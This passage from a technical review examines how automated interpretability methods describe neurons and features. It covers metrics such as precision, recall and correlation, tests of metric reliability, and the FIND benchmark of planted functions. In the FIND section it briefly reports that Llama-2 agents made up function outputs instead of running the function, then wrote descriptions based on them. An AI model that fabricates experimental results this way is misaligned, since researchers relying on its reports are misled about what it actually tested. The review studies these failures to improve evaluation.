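| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revising the descriptions raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10, and five rounds gave most of the benefit. This main comparison is between two versions of NeuronScope that both split the neuron into groups, so it does not show how much the splitting helps.

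It is also hard to know how many of the groups are real, because a stricter standard of similarity in the clustering step would produce more of them. Llama's neurons may respond to twice as many things as Gemma's, or the interpreter may have written longer lists for them. A test on neurons with a known number of concepts would help settle this. Because the first stage uses only the top texts, a concept that activates the neuron more weakly never gets a group. *SAGE* (2025), which also criticizes single descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, has an agent test several hypotheses on the feature itself.

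### What the strongest examples leave out

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be very unrepresentative of all the inputs that activate it. Suppose a neuron has activations of 9 or 10 on texts about chess and 7 or 8 on texts about cooking, and a collection of a million texts contains 100 about chess and 10,000 about cooking. The 20 texts with the highest activations are all about chess, so the interpreter writes "chess", although 99 per cent of the texts that activate the neuron are about cooking.

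A score based on top texts would seldom expose the mistake. Under the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the 20 new top texts would again be about chess, and only about 5 per cent of the time would the five random texts include one on cooking.

The same problem occurs with real neurons. Choi and colleagues found that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the top range, where their descriptions might not apply. They also found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated texts. Using random texts as exemplars does not solve this, because most neurons are active so rarely that the interpreter would have little to work with, and Bills and colleagues found that top-activating texts gave better explanations.

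Exemplars chosen for high activation also lack near misses, which are similar inputs that activate the unit only weakly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds these for image units. Choi and colleagues' five random texts penalise very broad descriptions, but a random text is unlikely to be a near miss. They found that people who used the descriptions to alter a model's behaviour needed to know about related contexts in which a neuron stays inactive.

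### What free text gains and loses

Free text can express relations that a list of objects leaves out. Hernandez and colleagues studied one unit that responds to grass only near animals, and MILAN described others with phrases such as "the area on top of the line". Such units seem to matter for the network's accuracy. When the researchers deleted units from a ResNet-18, its accuracy fell faster if they started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions than if they chose units at random.

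People can also search free text for ideas that nobody thought of in advance. Hernandez and colleagues found their face units by looking for words such as "face" and "eyes". There were 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary photographs. In the classifier trained on pictures with stray text, a search for "text", "word" or "letter" returned 300 of 1,024 units. Deleting just 13 of them raised accuracy on pictures with misleading labels by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8 per cent. (They used those pictures to decide how many units to delete. Without that help, the gain was 3.1 points.)

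A drawback of these methods is that the model writing the description can always write something vague. MILAN gave the description "similar color patterns" to a unit that responded to sea life. Singh and colleagues' method described one component of BERT as "names of places, people, or things", which covers nearly all nouns. A person had described the same component as detecting conversions between units of measurement in parentheses. When the method missed the topic of a planted function, its answer was often also too broad, such as "language" for a function that responded to ungrammatical text.

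An interpreter's training also biases its descriptions. Most words in a language model's training data matter for their meaning, so the model may describe a neuron that responds to two letters in "stable" as responding to reliability. MILAN had the same weakness and a smaller range of concepts. It had not learned about brass instruments and called them noodle dishes. It described a unit that was active on the crowd at a sporting event as "athletes", which a caption for the whole picture would probably mention. A label retriever can make similar mistakes, but people can inspect its full list of possible answers, which they can't do for a language model.

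Even a good English description can leave readers unsure what it predicts. Two people can agree that a neuron responds to "financial investments" and disagree about whether it should respond to a sentence about buying a house. By contrast, a program can work out what one of Mu and Andreas's formulas predicts for every pixel. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) considers restricting interpreters to a more precise subset of English, but notes that readers would then need training to understand it. The paper suggests that a programming language might then be the better choice, although that would bring back the problem of vertical rails.

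## How descriptions are scored, and which scores can be trusted

There is no known correct description of a unit in a trained network to check a method's description against, so any claim that the method has recovered what the unit does depends on a score. Researchers have used many different scores, and some hardly change when a description is twice as broad as it should be.

### Four ways to score a description

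The most common procedure is probably to have human raters judge whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, as they did for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. A language model can also do the rating. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives the texts that most activate a sparse-autoencoder feature and returns a description and a score together.

Another procedure measures how much a unit's activations overlap with existing human labels for the data. Network Dissection does this with intersection over union (IoU). The procedure needs no new raters, but it can only score concepts that the labels cover.

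In simulation, a second model reads the description and predicts the unit's activations, as in the work of Bills and colleagues. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), their system and EleutherAI's Delphi dominate the scoring of sparse-autoencoder features. Delphi uses a simpler task called detection, in which the model decides only whether each text activates the feature, not how strongly each token does. The simpler task and a switch to open models together cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

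The last procedure generates new inputs from the description and runs the unit on them. Singh and colleagues did this with sentences, and *CoSy* does it with pictures.

### One calculation behind them all

Oikarinen and colleagues show that these procedures have the same mathematical form. Each scores a description $t$ of a unit $k$ with a function $s(a_k, c_t)$ of two lists, which have one number for each of the $n$ inputs in a probing dataset. The list $a_k$ holds the unit's activation on each input, and $c_t$ holds the probability that the description applies to each input, such as the share of raters who think it does.

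Their framework covers 19 earlier studies and 18 metrics. The studies differ in their metric, their source of $c_t$, their probing dataset, and whether each number refers to a whole input or to a single pixel or token. The framework does not fit tests such as MILAN's comparison with human-written sentences, which never uses the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because it assumes that each unit has one correct description.

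The simplest metrics treat the unit as either active or inactive and the description as either true or false. A true positive (TP) is an input that fits the description and activates the unit. A false positive (FP) fits the description but does not activate the unit, and a false negative (FN) activates the unit but does not fit the description. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

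Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description. Some papers swap these names because they treat the unit as a detector for the concept. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. IoU, which is $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

Pearson correlation also takes account of how strong each activation is:

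$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages of the two lists and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are their standard deviations. It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The recall, precision and IoU values are from their paper, and the F1 values follow from the same pictures.

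| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU and F1 score "pet" higher than all three.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

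Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two general tests. Both start with a description that fits a unit well. The missing-labels test makes the description too narrow by randomly deleting about half of its positive labels, which mark the inputs it applies to. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by randomly adding positive labels until there are about twice as many. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases.

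Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images, and the right description fits those 100 and no others. Every metric discussed so far gives it a score of 1. If a broader description also fits another 100 images, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 0.5. If a narrower description fits only 50 of the original 100, precision stays at 1 but recall falls to 0.5. In both cases, F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

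Accuracy, the share of images on which the description and the unit agree, falls only to 0.999 for the broad description and 0.9995 for the narrow one, because almost all the images neither fit the description nor activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures in their tests to this kind of imbalance. Metrics that work well for a unit active on half the inputs can fail for one that is rarely active, and sparse autoencoders are trained so that their features are rarely active.

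They ran the tests on units from trained vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale for over 90 per cent of units in every test. The table gives the results for the trained units. The last column is from a separate experiment on units whose function is known, mostly output neurons. It shows how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect.

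| Metric | Units whose score fell: missing labels | Units whose score fell: extra labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as used in INVERT | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
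| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Only the first five of the 18 metrics in the table clearly passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every cutoff for deciding that a description applies. Precision failed the missing-labels test but did almost as well as F1 on the known units, so the experiment on known units separates the metrics less sharply. Output neurons may also differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers want to describe.

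These tests alter descriptions at random, whereas the errors in real descriptions are not random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on one network using real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five metrics passed.

A metric can pass and still be poor. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages, so it changes if every activation rises by the same amount. That shift makes no difference to the network, because the next layer can cancel it out. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of one set of known units, cosine similarity's score for finding the right concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, or from 0.99 to 0.01 according to their text. They recommend correlation instead.

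### Why the strongest exemplars are not enough

Rating only the strongest exemplars measures recall. Raters see inputs that activate the unit and check whether the description fits them. They never see an input that fits the description but leaves the unit inactive, so they would give the description "animal" full marks for the pets neuron. *ScopeSAE*'s score has the same weakness, since GPT-4o sees only the top texts. *ScopeSAE* also compares GPT-4o's annotations with people's, but agreement on the top texts would not show that a description holds for other texts.

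A few random inputs seldom reveal that a description is too broad, so adding them does not solve the problem. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. When Oikarinen and colleagues compute correlation on such a mixture, it fails the extra-labels test.

Generated inputs have the opposite weakness. Generated pictures of dogs would show that dogs activate the pets neuron, but not that cats do too. The comparison images may include cats, but the scoring procedure counts them only as "not dogs". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated inputs and recall with existing data, then combining them into an F1 score.

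Researchers often rely on top exemplars because they are cheap to rate, whereas correlation requires raters to judge every input in the probing dataset. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025, later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*) estimate that this would cost about $600 per description with three raters per image. The raters also got about 13 per cent of labels wrong. If a concept appeared in 50 images out of 50,000, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

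Their solution is to show raters mostly the images that affect the correlation most, then weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. They choose these images using the unit's activations and estimates of which images contain the concept. The estimates come from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They also combine the ratings with SigLIP's estimates, so that one mistaken rating counts for less. With 90 images and two raters per image, the cost falls to $0.72 per description, and the expected error in the correlation is about 12 per cent.

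### Comparing methods on one scale

*CoSy* was an early attempt to compare different kinds of description on one scale. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) score each description in three steps:

1. An image generator makes 50 pictures from the description.
2. The network runs on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Two metrics compare the unit's activations on the two sets.

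One metric is the AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph. The other is the difference between the average activations on the generated pictures and the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation on the control set. As a check, Kopf and colleagues scored output neurons, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four networks, while random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

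They then compared INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT's average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, CLIP-Dissect's from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT selects its labels by AUC, which may have given it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect scored highest on the difference in average activation in five of the six networks.

This mainly compared label retrieval with captioning. Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to single labels and did not test Mu and Andreas's formula search. Scores were also lower in the early layers of a ResNet-18, where descriptions often named complex objects for units that seemed to detect simple patterns.

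Both of CoSy's metrics fail the missing-labels test. Suppose a unit responds equally to all breeds of dog, and 12 per cent of the control photographs show dogs. Pictures generated from the word "pug" will activate the unit more than the 88 per cent of photographs without dogs, and more than the dog photographs about half the time, giving an AUC of 0.94. Pictures generated from the word "dog" will also score 0.94, so the AUC does not show that "pug" is too narrow.

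MILAN's main problem was that it often gave vague descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". CoSy's metrics penalise broad descriptions, but such phrases are also hard for image generators to draw, which Kopf and colleagues think contributed to MILAN's low scores.

In the crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues also scored the three methods by correlation across the whole probing dataset, using concept labels from SigLIP, so their results can be used to check this ranking. The two studies used different units in the ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

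| Method | CoSy AUC, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | CoSy AUC, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| INVERT, single labels | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

MILAN comes last by both measures, so its low ranking does not depend on CoSy's choice of metrics. The order of the other two is less certain. CoSy shares several authors with INVERT, and the crowdsourcing study shares two with CLIP-Dissect, so neither comparison is fully independent.

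The crowdsourcing study also tested formulas. On the ResNet-50, INVERT's correlation was 0.23 with formulas and 0.19 with single labels, while Mu and Andreas's formulas scored 0.14 and Network Dissection's single labels scored 0.12. On the ViT-B/16, INVERT's formulas did slightly worse than its single labels (0.11 against 0.13), so a formula that raises the metric used in the search does not necessarily raise the correlation.

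Linear Explanations, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, scored highest. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Even with a single concept, its average correlation on the ResNet-50 was 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation.

Human raters then judged the five best methods, each limited to simple descriptions. Linear Explanations averaged 0.19 and CLIP-Dissect 0.16, while INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, an interpretability agent, averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models write overly specific descriptions because they concentrate on the strongest activations, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit. Linear Explanations used SigLIP, which the researchers also relied on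 partly to choose the images and interpret the ratings. Linear Explanations still came first when they left SigLIP's estimates out of the final labels.

### Checking GPT-4's explanations for both kinds of error

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that Bills and colleagues had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6 per cent.

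To find false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the passages fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest.

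Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50, and average F1 0.56. For example, one neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence and did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these high-scoring explanations, the simulation score did not predict F1 (correlation −0.1).

Huang and colleagues describe how a poor explanation can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses the five texts that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random texts will include it only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed. A test that draws examples matching the explanation would include "2001" about half the time.

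Oikarinen and colleagues later made the same diagnosis more generally. Because half the texts in the simulation score are top exemplars, the score behaves much like recall, and an explanation that is too broad can still score well. This explains the low precision but not the low recall. Recall was probably low because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from the strongest activations. Their test was therefore stricter than GPT-4's task, but it was fair if "days of the week" is read as an account of everything the neuron does.

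### What a good score leaves open

Even a high correlation shows only that a description fits a unit on the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues cite Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), who found BERT neurons whose top exemplars suggested a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the reliance on top exemplars, but also recommend checking descriptions on several datasets.

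A good score also does not show that the model uses the unit in the way the description suggests. Every metric in their framework concerns how inputs affect a unit's activation. How that activation affects the model's output may need a separate description. *SAEExplainer* therefore reports both an input score and an output score for each set of explanations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related problem with a white-box method that scores a description by how well another model can reconstruct an activation from it. A false statement can score as well as a true one if its wording leads to a similar reconstruction. The paper contrasts reconstruction scores with intervention tests, which change the internal state that a description refers to.

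Huang and colleagues ran an intervention test of this kind on GPT-2 XL. For example, they could run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the activations of some neurons, and insert those activations while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Their tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. For each task, they selected neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's confidence that the relevant concept explained them, and by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

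On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than random ones, though those for numbers did somewhat better. The neurons whose activations followed the concept had much larger effects on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. These groups still contained hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, although Bills and colleagues had written a separate explanation for each neuron.

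## Tests on functions whose rule is known

Experts can be wrong about what a network component does, so agreement with an expert is weak evidence that a description is right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

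A *planted function*, whose rule the experimenters write themselves, avoids this problem. The method under test can run the function but not read it, and the experimenters check the resulting description against the rule. Bills and colleagues used 19 such puzzles, Singh and colleagues used 54 functions, and Schwettmann and colleagues built 2,275 for FIND ("function interpretation and description").

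### The functions

| Type | Number | Example | Added difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | $x \mapsto ax + b$ | Noise, composition, local exceptions, approximation |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | Composition |
| Concept | 200 | High output for words about road transport | 60 functions respond to two concepts |
| Relation | 75 | Country → capital | 50 functions have a local exception |

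The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves, square roots and the activation functions used in neural networks, each with a random scale and offset. Fifteen per cent are sums or products of two simpler functions. About 15 per cent have random noise in their outputs, and a similar share have a region where the usual rule doesn't apply and the output stays close to the function's overall average. This region can be an interval 5 to 20 units wide, everything to one side of a point, or everything outside such an interval. Another 15 per cent are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula, so even the correct formula fits them only approximately.

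Seventy per cent of string functions chain simple operations. For example, reversing a word and then replacing each "a" with "b" turns "apple" into "elppb".

The concept functions imitate neurons. For each one, Schwettmann and colleagues instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is related to a certain concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

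where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. The 60 functions with two concepts imitate polysemantic neurons.

Vicuna also runs the relation functions, which cover 25 relations. Each relation has a plain version and two versions with different exceptions. For example, one version of the capitals function has the South American exception and another fails for Asian countries.

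A language model computes these functions, so they follow their rules less exactly than the numeric and string functions do. Schwettmann and colleagues asked people to list ten words for each concept. The functions gave these words an average output of 0.85, and words listed for other concepts 0.08. But the hiking function averaged only 0.38 on its own words, and the function for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated ones. On relations, Vicuna was right 91 per cent of the time. An interpreter could therefore describe a function's behaviour correctly and still disagree with the official rule.

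### The agent's query loop

The interpretability agent in FIND is an ordinary language model with a prompt and one command. The prompt states the type of input and asks for a description of the function. The command runs the function on as many inputs as the agent chooses and returns the outputs. The agent can then query again or write its final description, which ends the run. For numeric and string functions, it also writes code to reproduce the function. Runs with GPT-4 averaged 4.1 exchanges with the function.

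Its run on the road-transport function went as follows:

1. It tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" scored 0.98 and nothing else scored above 0.002.
2. It tried four words for emotions along with "bicycle", which scored 0.41, and "airplane", which scored 0.001. It concluded that the function had something to do with transport.
3. It tried eight more words. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" 0.0004.
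4. It tried more vehicles. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter" and "submarine" scored about 0.001.

The agent then described the function as selective for "ground transportation vehicles". This is close, but it includes trains, and "train" had already scored low in the agent's own tests. The agent also never tried words such as "motorway" or "driver", so it had no evidence that the function responds only to vehicles.

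The weaker models often ran no experiments. Llama-2 tended to make up the outputs instead. On the journalism function, its 13-billion-parameter version reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" without running the function, then described it as responding to physical objects.

### How FIND scores an answer

For a numeric function $f$, the score depends on the agent's code $g$. It is the normalised mean squared error over inputs from −128 to 128:

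$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}.$$

Perfect code scores 0, and code that always returns 0 scores 1. Anything below 0.1 counts as a success.

The denominator of the NMSE is the average square of the function, not its variance, so a large offset makes the test much easier. Suppose the function is $5\sin(x) + 20$ and the agent's code returns 20 for every input. The average squared error is 12.5 and the average square of the function is 412.5, so the NMSE is 0.03. The code passes, although it misses the wave. Functions such as $1/x$ have enormous values near zero, so the score depends mostly on the few test points closest to zero.

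For string functions, the benchmark runs the agent's code on ten test strings and accepts only exact matches.

Descriptions in words need a different test. An evaluator model reads the description and three input-output pairs, one from the function in question and two from other functions of the same type, and has to pick the one that fits the description. For a concept function it sees only inputs, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function has ten of these questions, and guessing would get a third of them right on average.

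The evaluator is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this task. Given the true description, it chose correctly 96 per cent of the time for strings, 98 per cent for concepts and almost always for relations. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its training data included true descriptions of the same functions. Its agreement with people is more convincing evidence. Three workers answered the same questions about a sample of GPT-4's descriptions of concept and relation functions, and their scores for each function correlated with the evaluator's at about 0.9.

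Even with a reliable evaluator, the questions can be too easy. The description "ground transportation vehicles" would clearly point to a word like "lorry" if the alternatives were about poetry and Switzerland. It would be ambiguous only if an alternative came from a closely related concept such as rail transport. If the alternatives were drawn at random, with equal probability, from the other 139 single concepts, rail transport would come up in at least one of the ten questions only about 13 per cent of the time.

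Schwettmann and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 to compare each description directly with the true one. It judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function, and it rated "maps countries to capitals" as very similar to the same rule with the South American exception. A later benchmark, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), still uses direct comparison for its programs and formal languages, and GPT-4o scores each description from 0 to 10.

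### Results by type of function

| Task | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions, code | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| String functions, code | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| String functions, description | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Concepts, agent alone | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts, given examples only | not tested | not tested | 0.89 |
| Concepts, given examples and own queries | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
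| Relations, agent alone | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relations, given examples only | not tested | not tested | 0.74 |
| Relations, given examples and own queries | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 was the best agent on every task, and it usually found functions with several parts harder than simple ones. The most striking gap was on string functions, where its code scored 0.23 and its descriptions scored 0.82. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For a function that reverses a word and replaces each "a" with "b", the description "reverses the word" is incomplete, but it would still lead the evaluator to choose "apple → elppb" over "apple → APPLE". Code that only reversed the word would return "elppa" and fail on that input.

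The scores for descriptions also overstate how good the descriptions are, because guessing alone earns a third of the marks. If each description either settled all ten questions or left the evaluator to guess, a score of 0.56 would mean that only 34 per cent of the descriptions settled the questions, and 0.82 would mean 73 per cent. Real descriptions often fall between these two cases. Llama-2 scored about 0.47 on relations even though it often ran no experiments, so a description can apparently do better than chance when it is based on very little evidence.

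Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. They don't say how they combined results across the different types of function, and the failure rate depends heavily on the method. Treating the GPT-4 agent's scores as success rates and weighting them by the number of functions of each type gives a failure rate of about 68 per cent if string functions are scored on code, and 42 per cent if they are scored on descriptions.

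### What the given examples contribute

The "given examples only" rows test whether the agent's queries improve its descriptions. GPT-4 receives ten inputs with their outputs and has to describe the function without running it again. The benchmark's table labels this condition "GPT-4 (MILAN)" because MILAN also writes its descriptions from a fixed set of exemplars, but the condition doesn't use MILAN's captioning model and so doesn't test MILAN itself.

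The ten inputs also make the rule easier to work out. The two relevant ones come from a list that people wrote for the function, knowing its rule. Nobody could write such a list for a real unit, whose rule is unknown. For the Greek mythology function, the list might supply "Athena" and "Zeus", which would score close to 1 while the eight distractors scored close to 0, making the rule fairly obvious.

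An agent without examples has to find relevant words for itself. Agents tended to start with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which can help identify a function for road transport but not one for the Walt Disney Company. The difference between 0.56 and 0.89 on concepts therefore largely reflects the difficulty of finding a first relevant word. GPT-3.5's results support this, since its score rose from 0.39 to 0.88, close to GPT-4's, when it had the same examples and made some queries of its own.

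Once GPT-4 had the examples, making its own queries left its score on concepts at 0.89 but raised its score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92. A relation leaves more to find out after the first relevant input. For example, a function that returns Berlin for Germany might be returning either the capital or the largest city, and an agent can find out which by querying Australia.

These results only partly support the claim in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024), an MIT article, that the agents outperform existing approaches. Working alone, the GPT-4 agent scored slightly higher than the examples-only condition on relations and far lower on concepts. When given the examples, it scored clearly higher on relations and matched the examples-only condition on concepts. The relevant scores for an investigator with no starting examples are 0.56 and 0.78.

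### A drop in the wrong place

One of the numeric functions in FIND is

$$f(x) = -4.5\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\right) + 5.2.$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Here a negative factor flips it, so the output is about 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around an input of 5.7, and is about 0.7 for higher inputs.

The GPT-4 agent first tried both ends of the range and zero, and got outputs of 9.7 at one end and 0.7 at the other. After six more inputs, it concluded that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50. It then queried every whole number in that range. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8, which shows exactly where the drop is.

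Its description put the drop between −6 and 0. It also said that this interval was noisy and reported it as a region of unexpected behaviour, although the function has no noise and no exception. The code it wrote is equivalent to this:

```
if x <= -6: return 9.7
elif x <= 0: return 9.7 - 9 * ((x + 6) / 6)**2
else: return 0.7
```

To find the NMSE, we can add up the squared error over the whole range. Between −6 and 0 the true output is still about 9.7, while the code's output falls away from it, which gives

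$$\int_{-6}^{0} 81\left(\frac{x+6}{6}\right)^4 dx \approx 97.$$

Above 0 the code returns 0.7, but the true output stays near 9.7 until shortly before 5.7:

$$\int_{0}^{128} (f(x) - 0.7)^2\,dx \approx 424.$$

The square of the function itself adds up to about 12,602 over the same range, so

$$\text{NMSE} \approx \frac{97 + 424}{12{,}602} \approx 0.04.$$

This is well below 0.1, so the code would pass.

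The score tests whether the agent found the two levels, since code that returned a single constant would score at least 0.41 and fail. But it averages over 256 units, and the agent's code is badly wrong on only about ten of them. If the function were a clean step between the same two levels, the agent could misplace the step by more than 15 units and still pass. At 3, the code returns 0.7 instead of 9.7, and this error can't be seen from the score.

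More queries would not have helped here, because the agent already had outputs that contradicted its description. It needed to check its answer against them. For an input of 5, its code returns 0.7, but it had recorded an output of 8.05. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent, for image models, that makes a similar check. It tests its conclusion on new images and returns to forming hypotheses if the model's responses don't match.

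### Exceptions that the agents missed

Agents almost always missed the exceptions in relation functions, such as South America in the capitals function, but this hardly affected their scores. They scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on plain ones. Only two of the ten test questions come from inside the exception, so an agent that misses it can still get eight right. It may well get the other two right too. If the evaluator has read "maps countries to capitals" and has to choose between "Peru → undefined", "ruby → red" and a pair about an opera, it will probably choose the Peru pair, the only one about a country, even though the description is wrong about Peru. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient, and suggest adding more questions from the exception to measure whether an interpreter can detect one.

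Code that misses an exception in a numeric function can similarly pass. Suppose the function returns $x$, except between 85 and 95, where it returns roughly 0 (its average over the whole range). Code that returns $x$ everywhere has an NMSE of about 0.06 and passes. If the interval were near $x = 0$ instead, the error would be even smaller. The agents also return the interval where they think the exception applies, which could be scored separately, but the main results for numeric functions are based only on the code.

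Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the missed exceptions to limited sampling, which is plausible for small exceptions such as South America. But many of FIND's exceptions are larger. One version of the function that maps heads of state to their countries fails for men, and another fails for women. There are similar pairs for politicians and other well-known people, and for books written before and after 1900. In each pair, one of the two exceptions must cover about half the inputs or more. Five random inputs would miss an exception that covers half the inputs only 3 per cent of the time. If the agents missed these too, limited sampling is probably not the whole explanation.

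There are at least two other possible explanations. The agent is asked first for "a good simple description" that explains most of the function's behaviour, and only afterwards about parts of the domain where the rule fails, so it could reasonably leave out a few odd outputs. Vicuna may also not have applied the exceptions every time. Its 91 per cent accuracy on relations is an average, which doesn't show how often it returned "undefined" when it was supposed to. If it gave the capital of Peru anyway, the agent was right to leave out the exception.

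Numeric exceptions should be much easier to find, because the agent can send a grid of evenly spaced inputs in one command. The agent that misplaced the drop had sent 101 inputs in a single message. Countries and operas have no equivalent grid, so the agent has to think of ways a rule might fail, such as by continent, language or date, and test each one.

### Newer models

All these scores come from models released in 2023. No one appears to have published a rerun of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how much of the 48 per cent failure rate remains.

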